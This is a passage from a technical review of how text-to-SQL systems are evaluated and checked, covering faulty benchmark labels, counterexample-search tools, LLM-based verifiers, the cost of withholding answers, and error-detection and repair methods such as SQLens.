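Sometimes both queries are defensible. One BIRD question asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and then diagnosed with Behcet disease did not stay in hospital. The gold query uses COUNT(T1.id) after joining patients to their examinations, so it counts a patient once for each matching examination. The generated query uses COUNT(DISTINCT patient.id) and counts each patient once. Both return 2 on BIRD's database, but they would return different counts if any patient had more than one matching examination. Klopfenstein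 and colleagues consider the question ambiguous because a hospital might want to know its workload or the number of people. The words "how many male patients" favour the number of people, but a counterexample cannot show which one the person asking meant.

### Which databases could really occur

Some counterexamples depend on data that no real database would contain. One BIRD question asks for the average build-up speed of a football team. The generated query uses AVG, which ignores missing values, while the gold query divides the sum by the number of rows. SpotIt found that the queries disagree on a table with two speeds, one missing and the other −2, but no speed is missing in BIRD's data.

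*SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to rule out such cases. It extracts patterns from the benchmark's own database, such as a numeric column's range, a column's permitted categories, or the absence of empty values. This produced 6,264 constraints, of which an LLM kept the 1,916 it judged would hold beyond the existing data. CSC-32B scored 63.43 per cent with these constraints and 60.10 per cent without them. Across the ten systems, the drop from the official score was 6.1 to 8.8 points.

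The LLM's review is necessary because a pattern in the data may be accidental. In one pair of queries, the generated query required a district's average income to be above 8,000, while the gold query also accepted exactly 8,000. Incomes in BIRD's database range from 8,110 to 12,541. A constraint that kept incomes within that range would have excluded 8,000, the only income on which the queries disagree, so the LLM relaxed it. But the LLM can only guess what future data will contain. It accepted the constraint that a team's build-up speed is never missing but not the constraint that a racing driver's nationality is never missing, although both columns are complete in BIRD's database.

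These choices change how many queries count as wrong. *ParSEval*, a program by Chen, Miao and colleagues that also generates test databases, leaves some of these choices to users, who decide which rules about keys the data must obey and whether duplicate rows matter.

### SQL that the solver cannot translate

SpotIt does not support window functions, which calculate a value for each row from a group of related rows, such as its rank by height. It also cannot translate recursive queries, which build a result by repeatedly applying a step to their own output. These gaps matter little on BIRD, where SpotIt could translate 94 to 97 per cent of the queries it had to check.

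Coverage was much lower on 135 questions from Spider 2.0. Among queries that had passed the official test, SpotIt could check only 60.9 per cent of those by a system called OmniSQL and 50.9 per cent of those by GPT-5, or about 29 of 57. About half of the unsupported queries used window functions. SpotIt found databases on which eight of GPT-5's checked queries gave different results from the gold query, which lowered GPT-5's score from 42.2 to 36.3 per cent. This drop was smaller than on BIRD, but the 28 or so queries that SpotIt could not check still counted as correct.

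Solver-based tools fail more often on other database programs, because each program has its own version of SQL. An and Rigger tested SpotIt and two other such tools on a PostgreSQL version of BIRD Mini-Dev, and each tool failed to process at least 44 per cent of the query pairs. On a benchmark for Microsoft's SQL Server, each failed to process at least 95 per cent.

### Random and machine-written databases

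An and Rigger's own program, SQLWitness, avoids translation by running both queries on randomly generated data in the actual database program. It chooses whole numbers from a short list: two arbitrary values, an empty value, and any constants in the queries, along with the numbers just below and above them. For example, the condition age >= 20 adds 19, 20 and 21. SQLWitness enlarges the tables as it searches, and stops when the conditions in the queries have produced no new outcomes for a while.

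SQLWitness processed all 26,665 query pairs it was tested on, taking an average of 0.12 seconds per pair. On Spider and BIRD, at least one of SQLWitness, ParSEval and VeriEQL separated 1,111 pairs. SQLWitness separated 923 of these in all ten runs and missed 50 in every run. For example, it could not distinguish sorting by longitude from sorting by the absolute value of longitude, because its list of values had no negative numbers. VeriEQL separated 54 per cent of the 50 pairs that SQLWitness always missed, so the two methods work better together than either alone.

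An earlier method, test-suite evaluation, also uses random databases. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, made slightly altered copies of each gold query, such as by changing > to >= or dropping a condition. They generated 1,000 random databases for each schema in the original Spider benchmark. They kept a database only if the gold query and an altered copy gave different results on it, and no database already kept had distinguished that pair. A single database failed to distinguish about 5 per cent of the altered copies from the gold query, and the 1,000 databases together failed on less than 1 per cent. Researchers can reuse the test suite for any number of systems, but it isn't guaranteed to catch mistakes unlike the alterations, whereas SpotIt runs a new search for each generated query.

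*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) uses an LLM to write the test database from the question and the schema, without the gold query. One step selects the relevant tables and columns, a second fills them with rows, and a third reviews the data and can trigger another attempt. A generated query must match the gold query on both the original database and the new one. On BIRD, the scores of five systems fell by 6.3 to 9.1 points when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the data.

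Some of that drop may come from faulty test data. In a sample of 500 BIRD questions, the gold query returned nothing on 84 of the new databases. In 40 of these, SynSQL had left out a table or column that the gold query needed, and in the other 44 the values did not fit the query. For example, one gold query looked for accounts marked "OWNER", while the new data had "owner". A correct query that ignored capitalization would return a row, fail to match the gold query's empty result, and be marked wrong.

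SynSQL can generate a database without the gold query, so a similar method could produce test data for a deployed system. But SynSQL, like SpotIt, still needs the gold query to check the result.

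## Checking a query when no reference answer exists

Alrashed and colleagues at Google tested three verifiers that were given only the request, the schema and the candidate query. At their strictest, the verifiers together caught 64 per cent of the wrong queries but also rejected about a third of those labelled correct.

### Three verifiers

The simplest method is direct critique, in which an LLM reads the request, the schema and the query, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt comes from an earlier benchmark, *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024). Many text-to-SQL systems already include a step like this, so it serves as the baseline.

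The second verifier uses back-translation. One model receives the query and the schema and writes the question that the query answers. It must not see the original request, because it might then describe what the query was supposed to do. Another model compares this question with the request and scores the match from 1 to 5, and the verifier accepts a 4 or 5. Given the shop's COUNT(customer_id), the first model should write something like "How many orders did customers place in March 2026?", and the second should detect that the shop owner asked about customers. The check can still fail if the first model words the question loosely, since "How many customers placed orders in March?" would hide the mistake.

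The third is synthetic execution, which works like a unit test. In the version with the lowest false acceptance rate, a model generates a plausible answer to the request, then a small database in which that answer is true. The verifier runs the query on this database and accepts it only if the result matches the generated answer. In the other version, the model generates the data first and works out the answer from it. For the shop, the model might choose the answer 2 and write a table in which two customers placed a total of three orders in March. COUNT(customer_id) would return 3, and the verifier would reject the query. If each customer had only one order, the same query would return 2 and pass. Unlike SpotIt, this method doesn't search systematically, so it catches the error only if the model includes a repeat customer.

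Inventing data has practical advantages over using the company's own. A real database is usually too large for a model to read, and a random sample of its rows may contain nothing relevant to the request. The model can also add duplicates, zeros and missing values to invented data on purpose, although Alrashed and colleagues acknowledge that it does not do so exhaustively.

### What the verifiers accepted and rejected

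The test questions came from BIRD, the original Spider benchmark and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark built on public data sets. For each question, the team used the gold query, which it labelled correct, and a query from a leading text-to-SQL system, which it labelled correct if the result matched the gold query's. The wrong queries are therefore real mistakes by a good system, which are harder to spot than random errors. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, for all the checking.

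| Verifiers that must accept the query | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Back-translation | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| Critique and back-translation | 60.3% | 16.7% |
| Critique and synthetic execution | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Back-translation and synthetic execution | 40.2% | 30.5% |
| All three | 36.4% | 32.6% |
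| Any one of the three | 91.4% | 1.2% |

Each verifier on its own accepted more than half of the wrong queries. Direct critique rarely rejected a correct query, but it let through more than three-quarters of the wrong ones. The headline figure of 64 per cent of wrong queries caught comes from requiring all three verifiers to accept a query, which still let through 36.4 per cent of the wrong ones. The paper's conclusion attributes this result to back-translation and synthetic execution, but those two alone caught only about 60 per cent.

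Combining verifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two verifiers erred independently, the share of wrong queries that passed both would be the product of their false acceptance rates. The measured share was close to that product for critique and synthetic execution (46.3 per cent against 46.1) and for back-translation and synthetic execution (40.2 against 39.2), but well above it for critique and back-translation (60.3 against 51.0). This is probably because critique and back-translation both only read the query, so they overlook many of the same mistakes, while synthetic execution runs it on data and gains new information.

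Synthetic execution rejected 28.6 per cent of the queries labelled correct on BIRD but 11.7 per cent on Spider. Part of that difference probably comes from BIRD's faulty gold queries, which a good verifier should reject.

### What withholding answers costs

Alrashed and colleagues report the coverage and selective accuracy of each setting when the system withholds whatever the verifiers reject. For 1,000 requests, their figures translate into these outcomes:

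| Setting | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 730 | 270 | 0 |
| Direct critique | 684 | 211 | 105 |
| Critique and synthetic execution | 547 | 128 | 325 |
| All three | 492 | 100 | 408 |

With all three verifiers, selective accuracy rises from 73 to 83 per cent, but the system withholds more right answers (238) than wrong ones (170).

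Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The idea of weighing the cost of an error against the cost of not answering is an old one, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $X$ points. Requiring all three verifiers then scores the same as answering everything when

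$$730 - 270X = 492 - 100X, \quad \text{so} \quad X = \frac{238}{170} \approx 1.4$$

If a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the three verifiers are better than none. But direct critique is a fairer comparison, because it is cheap and already common:

$$684 - 211X = 492 - 100X, \quad \text{so} \quad X = \frac{192}{111} \approx 1.7$$

At penalties between 1.7 and about 2, critique with synthetic execution still scores higher than all three together. At about 2, Alrashed and colleagues report 0.292 points per request for both settings.

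The three-verifier system scores below zero once the penalty $X$ exceeds 4.9, because it still shows 100 wrong answers for every 492 right ones. Above that penalty, a system that never answers would be better, since it scores zero. The paper suggests a penalty of 10 for high-stakes uses, at which the three-verifier system would lose about half a point per request. The three verifiers together are therefore the best of the tested options only for penalties between about 2 and 5.

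These figures hold only if the labels are right and withholding an answer has no downside. In practice, a user who gets no answer has to rephrase the request or ask an analyst, so the penalty for a wrong answer must be higher before withholding is the better choice.

### Which mistakes got through

The team read 40 of the queries by hand, ten for each combination of right or wrong and accepted or rejected. Here, a query counted as accepted only if it passed both back-translation and synthetic execution.

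Most of the wrong queries that passed returned the wrong columns or had loosened conditions. Some omitted a requested column or added an unrequested one. Others replaced "and" with "or", which returned extra rows even though the query looked much the same. Running a query should expose a missing column, unless the model's invented answer omits that column too.

Some of the correct queries that the verifiers rejected used an unusual method. For example, a query can find the largest value with MAX or by sorting the rows in descending order and taking the first. Others included unrequested safeguards, such as excluding empty values. Alrashed and colleagues attribute these rejections to differences from the benchmark's SQL, but neither verifier receives that SQL. More likely, the extra steps appeared in the back-translated question and made it look different from the request.

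### Were the rejected gold queries really correct?

Some of the apparent false rejections came from errors in the benchmark. One question was about acres burned in North Carolina, but its gold query selected New York. To find out how common this was, the team examined the 1,067 gold queries that synthetic execution had rejected. For 358 of them, the verifier had accepted the generated query for the same question, which suggests a problem with the gold query. For the other 709, it had rejected both queries, which might mean only that the test was bad.

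The team drew 15 gold queries from each of the two groups in each of the three benchmarks, 90 in all. It found faults in 43 of the 45 from the first group and 20 of the 45 from the second. These faults include ambiguous questions, which made up about a fifth of the sample. Scaling these results to the size of each group gives an estimate of about 674 faulty cases out of 1,067, or 63 per cent, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of 359 to 910 cases.

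The rest were mostly mistakes by the verifier. In one, the question asked for the average height of neutral superheroes, and the model had invented a database in which −1 stood for an unknown height. The query included the −1 in its average and failed the test. Several other queries failed because they returned an extra column.

After correcting for the faulty gold queries, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that synthetic execution has a false rejection rate of about 4 per cent instead of 17, and a false acceptance rate of about 41 per cent instead of 60. The lower false rejection rate is plausible, since the team looked directly at rejected queries. The false acceptance rate is less certain, because the audit recorded whether the gold query was wrong, which doesn't prove the generated query was right. The team also didn't sample the gold queries that the verifier accepted. Any faulty ones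 among them are false acceptances that the team counted as successes, and the audits of BIRD suggest there are many.

The same sampling limits the claim in the paper's abstract that flawed labels explain more than two-thirds of "generator failures", meaning generated queries whose results differ from the gold query's. The audit sampled gold queries that one verifier had rejected, which leaves out every failure where the verifier accepted the gold query. It can also include cases where the generator did not fail. In the question about cities in Orange County, for example, the faulty COUNT(city) and the generated COUNT(DISTINCT city) returned the same number. The audit therefore shows that a gold query rejected by synthetic execution is worth checking, but it does not show what share of the generator's apparent errors came from flawed labels.

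### Time and computing cost

Direct critique took 8 seconds and about 1,300 tokens per query. Tokens are the word fragments that LLM providers charge for. Back-translation took 41 seconds and at least 9,800 tokens, and synthetic execution took 51 seconds and at least 16,900. Both need two calls to the model. Adding worked examples to their prompts raised the token counts to about 22,800 and 24,900, respectively, and made both methods more lenient.

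Running all three verifiers in turn would take about 100 seconds and 28,000 tokens per request. Running them at the same time would cut the wait to roughly the time the slowest one takes, but would not reduce token use. Over 1,000 requests, the three verifiers use about 165,000 tokens for each wrong answer they withhold, compared with about 22,000 for direct critique. A wait of a minute or more may be acceptable for a monthly report, but probably not for someone exploring data one question at a time.

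### Repairing or replacing the query

A system can also use these checks to improve a query before anyone sees it. *GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-SQL system that does this with back-translation. An LLM writes a query, explains in plain language what the query does, and compares the explanation with the request. If they differ, the LLM rewrites the query, then chooses between the old and new versions based partly on the results they return.

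Back-translation made a small difference. On BIRD's development set, the system scored 63.23 per cent with it and 61.80 per cent without it, a difference of about 22 questions out of 1,534. The gain was largest on the hardest questions, at 2.8 points. Removing the final step, which tidies the query and repairs it if it fails or returns an empty result, lowered the score more, by 3.6 points. The paper's headline improvement of 5.8 points compares the whole system with an earlier one, so it does not measure the value of back-translation.

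Chen and colleagues also report 90.42 per cent on a version of BIRD that they corrected themselves. Their reviewers found 577 faulty examples, and the system had originally matched the gold query on only 40 of these (6.93 per cent). The reviewers therefore found faults in about 95 per cent of the examples the system had failed but only 4 per cent of those it had passed. Some gap is expected because faulty gold queries cause failures, but Jin and colleagues found errors in more than half of the Mini-Dev examples they audited. The low rate among the passes suggests that the reviewers examined the failures more closely, which would inflate the corrected score.

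Synthetic data can help a system choose between candidate queries. In *DPC*, Li, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a model write five queries for each request and grouped them by the result they returned. Their system takes one query from each of the two largest groups and invents a small database on which the two return different results. A model then writes a Python program that answers the request on the same data, and the system keeps the query whose result is closer to the Python program's. The researchers hope that models make different mistakes in Python than in SQL.

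With a small open model on Mini-Dev, this method scored 47.6 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for choosing the largest group. It corrected roughly a dozen of the largest group's wrong answers but replaced about seven right answers with wrong ones. With GPT-5, it scored 51.2 per cent, compared with 49.4 per cent for the largest group. A perfect choice among GPT-5's five candidate queries would have scored only 56.4 per cent, because none of the five was right for the remaining questions.

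Asking a model to review its own work also improves accuracy only slightly. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the queries it had written for 800 BIRD questions and asked it to revise them if necessary. Accuracy rose from 45.1 to 46.8 per cent. The model then reported at least 90 per cent confidence in 99 per cent of the revised queries, more than half of which were wrong.

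### Questions that have no answer

Some requests have no correct query because the database lacks the information. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark so that half of its test questions cannot be answered with SQL on the database provided. One asks for the average attendance capacity of a set of shows, but the database records only attendance. The system being tested averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4.

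Lee and colleagues tested 14 systems on possible and impossible questions about flights, university courses, health records and Spider's mixed databases. A system earned 1 point for answering a possible question correctly or refusing an impossible one, got nothing for refusing a possible question, and lost $c$ points for any other answer. A system that refused everything would score 50 per cent. With $c = 10$, only two of the 56 scores were higher than that. One of these systems answered a single Spider question correctly and refused all the others. The other scored 51.4 per cent on flights, but correctly answered only 9 per cent of the possible questions.

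The systems used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so their scores are out of date. The result for the critique prompt, which Alrashed and colleagues later borrowed, is more lasting. The prompt's error rates can be calculated by comparing one system's scores on the possible questions with and without the critique. On Spider it accepted about 65 per cent of the wrong queries and rejected 7 per cent of the correct ones, much as in the Google study. On the flight questions, the same prompt and checking model accepted only 3 per cent of the wrong queries but rejected 88 per cent of the correct ones. A company therefore can't assume that a verifier's published error rates will hold for its own database.

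The best-scoring system on flights filtered out impossible questions before writing SQL and used the critique afterwards. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) extends this design to medical records. Its system uses the steps a model has taken so far to estimate whether the answer will be right, and can refuse the question, stop early or withhold the finished answer.

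### Training a verifier

A small model trained to check queries could be much cheaper than repeated calls to an LLM. Richardson compared such models with other signals by measuring how often a correct query gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking whether the query ran and returned rows scored exactly 0.5, no better than chance. Counting how often the model wrote the same query in eight attempts scored 0.675. LLM judges scored from 0.72 to 0.78, and two judges from different companies did better together.

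Trained verifiers scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training but about 0.66 on new ones, where GPT-4o, which was not trained for the task, scored 0.71. More varied training data and a larger model did not close the gap. A trained verifier can still help a company with a fixed database. When the target was at most 20 per cent wrong among the answers shown, the system could answer 21 per cent of questions with a simple trained classifier and 9 per cent with the GPT-4o judge.

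Shukla and colleagues trained a verifier that did as well on new databases as on its training examples, but its accuracy was low on both. The verifier combines 67 features of the question and query, such as whether the query uses DISTINCT and whether its joins fit the schema. It made the right decision on 61 per cent of its 2,000 training examples and on 62 per cent of 1,521 generated queries for databases not used in training. It also accepted only 60 per cent of BIRD's gold queries. Errors in those queries may explain some of the rejections, but its training labels were also based on gold queries, so it may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

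### Promising a maximum error rate

A system can set its confidence threshold to limit the expected share of wrong answers, instead of choosing it by trial and error. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested a standard method for this, conformal risk control. For each question, a model writes 50 queries, and the system groups them by result. Its confidence is the share of queries in the largest group, and it answers only if that share reaches the threshold.

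The threshold comes from a set of $n$ questions with known answers. For each possible threshold $\lambda$, let $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ be the share of all $n$ questions that the system would answer wrongly. The method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the promised limit. With 254 questions and a limit of 10 per cent, the system may give at most 24 wrong answers on them. If later questions resemble these, the expected share of requests that get a wrong answer will also be at most 10 per cent.

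Whether the promise holds depends on what counts as wrong. When the team labelled answers by execution accuracy on the benchmark's single database, the share of wrong answers was close to the promised 10 per cent. Two SQL experts then reviewed the answers of two of the four models without seeing the labels, and judged 20.0 per cent of one model's answers and 17.2 per cent of the other's to be wrong.

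Stricter labels reduced the problem but did not solve it. The team also tried the test suites of Zhong and colleagues, which require two queries to agree on many databases. To stay within 10 per cent by that standard, three of the four models had to answer 14 to 17 per cent fewer of the questions. The experts judged that more than 60 per cent of the answers the test suites rejected were not wrong, and that 15 to 18 per cent of the answers the suites accepted were wrong.

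## Finding the wrong part of a query, by program and by user

A verifier that only accepts or rejects a query does not show what is wrong with it, and the database rarely does either. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 658 of the 667 wrong queries produced by the text-to-SQL model CodeS on BIRD ran without an error message. A person or program repairing such a query first has to find the faulty part.

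### Nine kinds of mistake

NL2SQL-BUGs is a benchmark for this task. It contains 2,018 pairs of a request and a query, of which 999 are wrong, and it sorts the errors into nine categories and 31 subcategories. Apart from the shop's two queries in the last row, these examples are shortened from the paper:

| Category | Request | Wrong SQL | Correct SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | Full names of superheroes | `SELECT superheroname` | `SELECT full_name` |
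| Table | All students and their grades, including students without courses | `student INNER JOIN enrollment` | `student LEFT JOIN enrollment` |
| Value | Courses that started after 1 January 2023 | `start_date > '01/01/23'` | `start_date > '2023-01-01'` |
| Operator | Patients outside the normal range of 150 to 450 | `FG <= 150 OR FG >= 450` | `FG < 150 OR FG > 450` |
| Condition | Grades in the Database course | `dept = 'CS'` | `name = 'Database'` |
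| Function | Average grade to two decimal places | `AVG(grade)` | `ROUND(AVG(grade), 2)` |
| Clause | Average grade for each course | No `GROUP BY` | `GROUP BY name` |
| Subquery | Name of the student with the most courses | A query that returns only the student's number | The same query inside another that looks up the name |
| Other | How many customers ordered | `COUNT(customer_id)` | `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` |

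Errors in columns and tables are the most common. In the table example, INNER JOIN drops every student who has no courses, while LEFT JOIN keeps them.

Many wrong queries look almost identical to correct ones. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) classifies the mistakes of four text-to-SQL systems on the original Spider benchmark. The best system, which used GPT-4, wrote 304 wrong queries, and changing a single word would have corrected 58 of them. On 280 of those 304 questions, at least one other system also failed. But when all four systems failed on a question, their errors affected the same parts of the query in only 7.8 per cent of cases. Comparing several systems' queries can therefore expose a problem even when none of them is right.

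To build NL2SQL-BUGs, two PhD students checked the gold queries in BIRD's development set and removed the faulty ones. Three text-to-SQL systems then wrote new queries for the remaining questions, and the team labelled each query by comparing its result with the gold query's. The two students classified the errors separately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, and settled their disagreements with a third expert's help.

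The labels do not quite fit the paper's definition of an error, which includes queries that return the right result only by coincidence. Liu and colleagues labeled queries by comparing their results on a single database, so a model that noticed a missing DISTINCT could be marked wrong.

### How well language models detected them

The team gave the pairs to six models from 2024 and early 2025 and asked whether each query matched its request. The models averaged 75.16 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

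| Model | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 14.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.8% | 32.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 13.8% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% | 14.6% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.4% | 13.3% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 17.7% | 39.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash have the same accuracy, but GPT-4o flags more correct queries and Gemini misses more wrong ones. Suppose a text-to-SQL system gets 80 of 100 requests right. At these rates, GPT-4o would flag about 17 of the 20 wrong queries but also 25 of the 80 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. Gemini would flag about 13 wrong queries and 11 correct ones.

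Five of these models were much stricter than the direct critique tested by Alrashed and colleagues, which accepted 77.5 per cent of wrong queries. The studies used different prompts and queries. Alrashed and colleagues used mistakes made by a leading system, while many of the mistakes in NL2SQL-BUGs come from weaker systems and are probably easier to spot.

Naming the type of error was much harder than detecting that something was wrong. GPT-4o named 83 per cent of the errors in sort order and 67 per cent of the missing conditions, but only 7 per cent of the errors involving DISTINCT. No other model did better on DISTINCT, and none of the six identified any cases of the wrong join type. An error counted as named if the correct type was among those the model listed, with no penalty for listing extra types. A model with a low score may still have flagged the faulty queries, but the explanations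 attached to its warnings are often unreliable.

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o, with examples from their taxonomy in the prompt, to look for mistakes in gold queries. They checked its findings by hand and confirmed 106 errors in BIRD's development set (6.91 per cent) and 16 in Spider's (1.55 per cent). The *MCI-SQL* team found errors in 26.9 per cent of the same BIRD set, so GPT-4o probably missed most of the faulty examples. Some of the errors it reported are also debatable. One Spider question asks for countries with a greater surface area than "any country in Europe". The gold query compares each country with the smallest in Europe, and the proposed correction compares it with the largest, but "any" can be read either way.

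### Combining evidence from the database and a model

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *SQLens*, describe a program that looks for specific symptoms in a query instead of asking a model for one overall judgement. Their main example is a BIRD question that asks how many of the clients who opened accounts in the Jesenik branch were women. The hint explains that column A2 holds region names and that women have gender = 'F'. In simplified form, the generated query was:

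```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT client.client_id)
FROM client
JOIN account ON client.client_id = account.account_id
JOIN district ON account.district_id = district.district_id
WHERE district.A2 = 'jesenik' AND client.gender = 'Female';
```

The query returns 0, while the gold query returns 26. It doesn't use the database's spelling of the place, "Jesenik", and it ignores the hint about gender. Correcting both conditions changes the result to 23, which is still wrong but no longer looks odd. The remaining fault is in the first join, which matches client numbers with account numbers as if they identified the same thing.

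SQLens has nine signals from the database. One runs each condition separately and reports any that no row satisfies, such as A2 = 'jesenik'. Another reports a result that is empty or has a column of only zeros or missing values. A third compares each join with the links between tables in the schema, which exposes the match between client and account numbers. To find unnecessary tables, SQLens identifies which tables supply the columns used outside the joins, here client and district, and searches for the smallest set of joins that connects them. Since these two can be joined directly, it reports the account table as unnecessary. Other signals check for values that occur in several columns, tables with similar structures, and misused subqueries or GROUP BY clauses.

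Five more signals come from an LLM. The model checks whether the query contradicts the hint, whether it has enough information to decide, and whether another column could also answer the question. It also links each part of the question to a part of the SQL, marks uncertain links, and gives an overall assessment of the query. In the Jesenik example, the comparison with the hint should show that gender = 'Female' is wrong.

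All these signals can be wrong, so SQLens has to estimate how far to trust each one. A signal that finds a problem counts as a vote that the query is wrong, and a signal that finds nothing abstains. Three further rules vote that the query is correct: one when no signal at all has fired, one when no database signal has, and one when no LLM signal has. SQLens then fits a statistical model to the votes on many queries, without knowing which queries are correct:

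$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left(-\log \sum_{Y} p_{\theta}(\Lambda, Y)\right)$$

$\Lambda$ is the set of votes, $Y$ is whether the query is correct, and $\theta$ describes how reliable the signals are and how they are connected. Since $Y$ is unknown, the formula sums over both possibilities and selects the $\theta$ that makes the observed votes most likely. Roughly, a signal gains weight if the others tend to agree with it. The fitted model gives each query a probability of being wrong, and SQLens trains a classifier on those probabilities. The classifier's prediction applies to the whole query, and information about the faulty clause comes from the individual signals.

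### What SQLens caught

Gong and colleagues tested SQLens on queries from four text-to-SQL systems on BIRD and three on Spider, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. They measured detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged queries that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong queries that are flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

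The paper reports that SQLens improves on the best method in which the model judges its own query by 25.78 per cent. This figure is the average difference in F1 points over the seven tests, and most of it comes from better recall. On the queries of CHESS, the most accurate of the systems, Claude caught 16 per cent of the wrong queries by judging them directly, while SQLens caught 45 per cent. Precision was similar, at 51 per cent for Claude and 53 per cent for SQLens.

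SQLens still had a false acceptance rate of 55 per cent on CHESS's queries. Its false rejection rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 19 per cent. On Spider, where the systems made fewer mistakes, SQLens made the right decision on 74 to 76 per cent of queries, while accepting every query would have been right for 78 to 80 per cent. SQLens is therefore more useful for choosing which queries to examine than for deciding which answers to withhold.

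Its most reliable signal, the report of an empty, zero or missing result, finds the errors that users are most likely to notice anyway. When this signal fired on BIRD, the query was wrong at least 98 per cent of the time, but it caught only 65 of the 490 errors in CHESS's queries. A plausible answer, such as 23 women in Jesenik, would not trigger it. Most of the signals that can catch a plausible answer were less reliable. The report of unnecessary tables was right 55 per cent of the time on CHESS's queries, because an extra table often leaves the result unchanged. The check on invalid joins was right at least 93 per cent of the time on BIRD, but it found only two errors by CHESS and 13 by MAC-SQL, another of the systems.

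### Repairing the query, and sometimes breaking it

For each signal that fires, SQLens writes a short report with the suspected clauses, an instruction for correcting them and a confidence level. The report on the Jesenik query lists the three tables it joins and the two it needs. An LLM chooses the most serious report and rewrites the query to address it. SQLens then repeats its checks and corrections until no signal fires or it reaches a limit. Fixing one fault can remove others, as when deleting the account table also deletes the invalid join. At the end, an LLM compares the original query with the revised one and keeps the one that fits the question better.

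The results on BIRD leave out queries that did not run in the first place:

| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong queries repaired | Correct queries broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 59.1% | 62.5% | 66 | 16 |
| DIN-SQL | 39.5% | 60.0% | 303 | 20 |
| MAC-SQL | 60.0% | 64.0% | 78 | 18 |
| CHESS | 67.9% | 69.7% | 40 | 12 |

The abstract's "up to 20%" gain is for DIN-SQL, by far the weakest system. Asking Claude to debug DIN-SQL's queries without an error report already raised accuracy by 15 points. For the other three systems, SQLens gained 1.8 to 4.0 points.

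SQLens fixed more queries than it broke in every test, but the ratio was lower for better systems. It fixed 15 of DIN-SQL's queries for each one it broke, but only about three of CHESS's. With the basic prompt, Claude fixed 22 queries and broke 21 when it debugged them unaided, so the error reports clearly helped. The final comparison between old and new queries made little difference. Without it, SQLens would have broken 14 of CHESS's correct queries instead of 12.

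Some of the damage may not be real, because Gong and colleagues judged the repairs by BIRD's gold queries, many of which are faulty. They also found repaired queries that still counted as wrong because their columns differed from the gold query's.

The Jesenik request asks about where clients opened their accounts, which could mean the client's district or the account's. The gold query uses the client's district. The paper says there is no link between clients and accounts, but another of its examples joins them through a third table, disp. If the two districts can differ, the shorter join may answer a different question from the one the user asked. SQLens favors the shorter join because of the database's structure, which doesn't show which district the user meant.

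SQLens makes about five LLM calls per query and takes up to 30 seconds. Its developers intend it for debugging after the fact, not for use while someone waits.

### People repairing queries with three kinds of help

The alternative is to show the query to the person who asked. Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 26 people at an American university. The 2024 paper reports the same experiment with a wider analysis of model errors. Nine participants were new to SQL, ten had intermediate knowledge and seven were experienced. Each had 45 minutes to correct as many faulty queries as possible, and they completed 22 on average.

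Participants could edit the SQL directly for every query, and for most queries they also had one of three tools. DIY divides the query into steps, explains each step in plain language and shows its result on sample data. SQLVis draws the query as a diagram of tables and their connections. MISP is a chatbot that asks the user which part is wrong and rewrites the query.

| Help available | Queries corrected | Average time |
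|---|---|---|
| Direct editing only | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. On the hardest questions, participants corrected only 30 per cent of the queries. Still, half of the participants ranked the step-by-step explanation most useful, and 16 of the 26 ranked the chatbot last. One participant asked the chatbot to change a column in the output, and it also changed a column in a join. Most participants thought the explanations helped them find errors, but half thought the explanations did not help them repair those errors. *DIY* lets users replace a column or value from a menu, but they have to add a missing clause by hand.

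With roughly 140 attempts per option, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit. Ning and colleagues also counted an attempt as direct editing if participants ignored their assigned tool. People were probably most likely to ignore a tool when they saw the error at once, which would make direct editing look better than it was.

Every query in the experiment was wrong, and the task was to correct it. Users of a real system do not know whether a query contains an error. The results therefore measure how well people repair a query once they suspect an error, but not how often they would suspect one.

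### Checking a current system's answers

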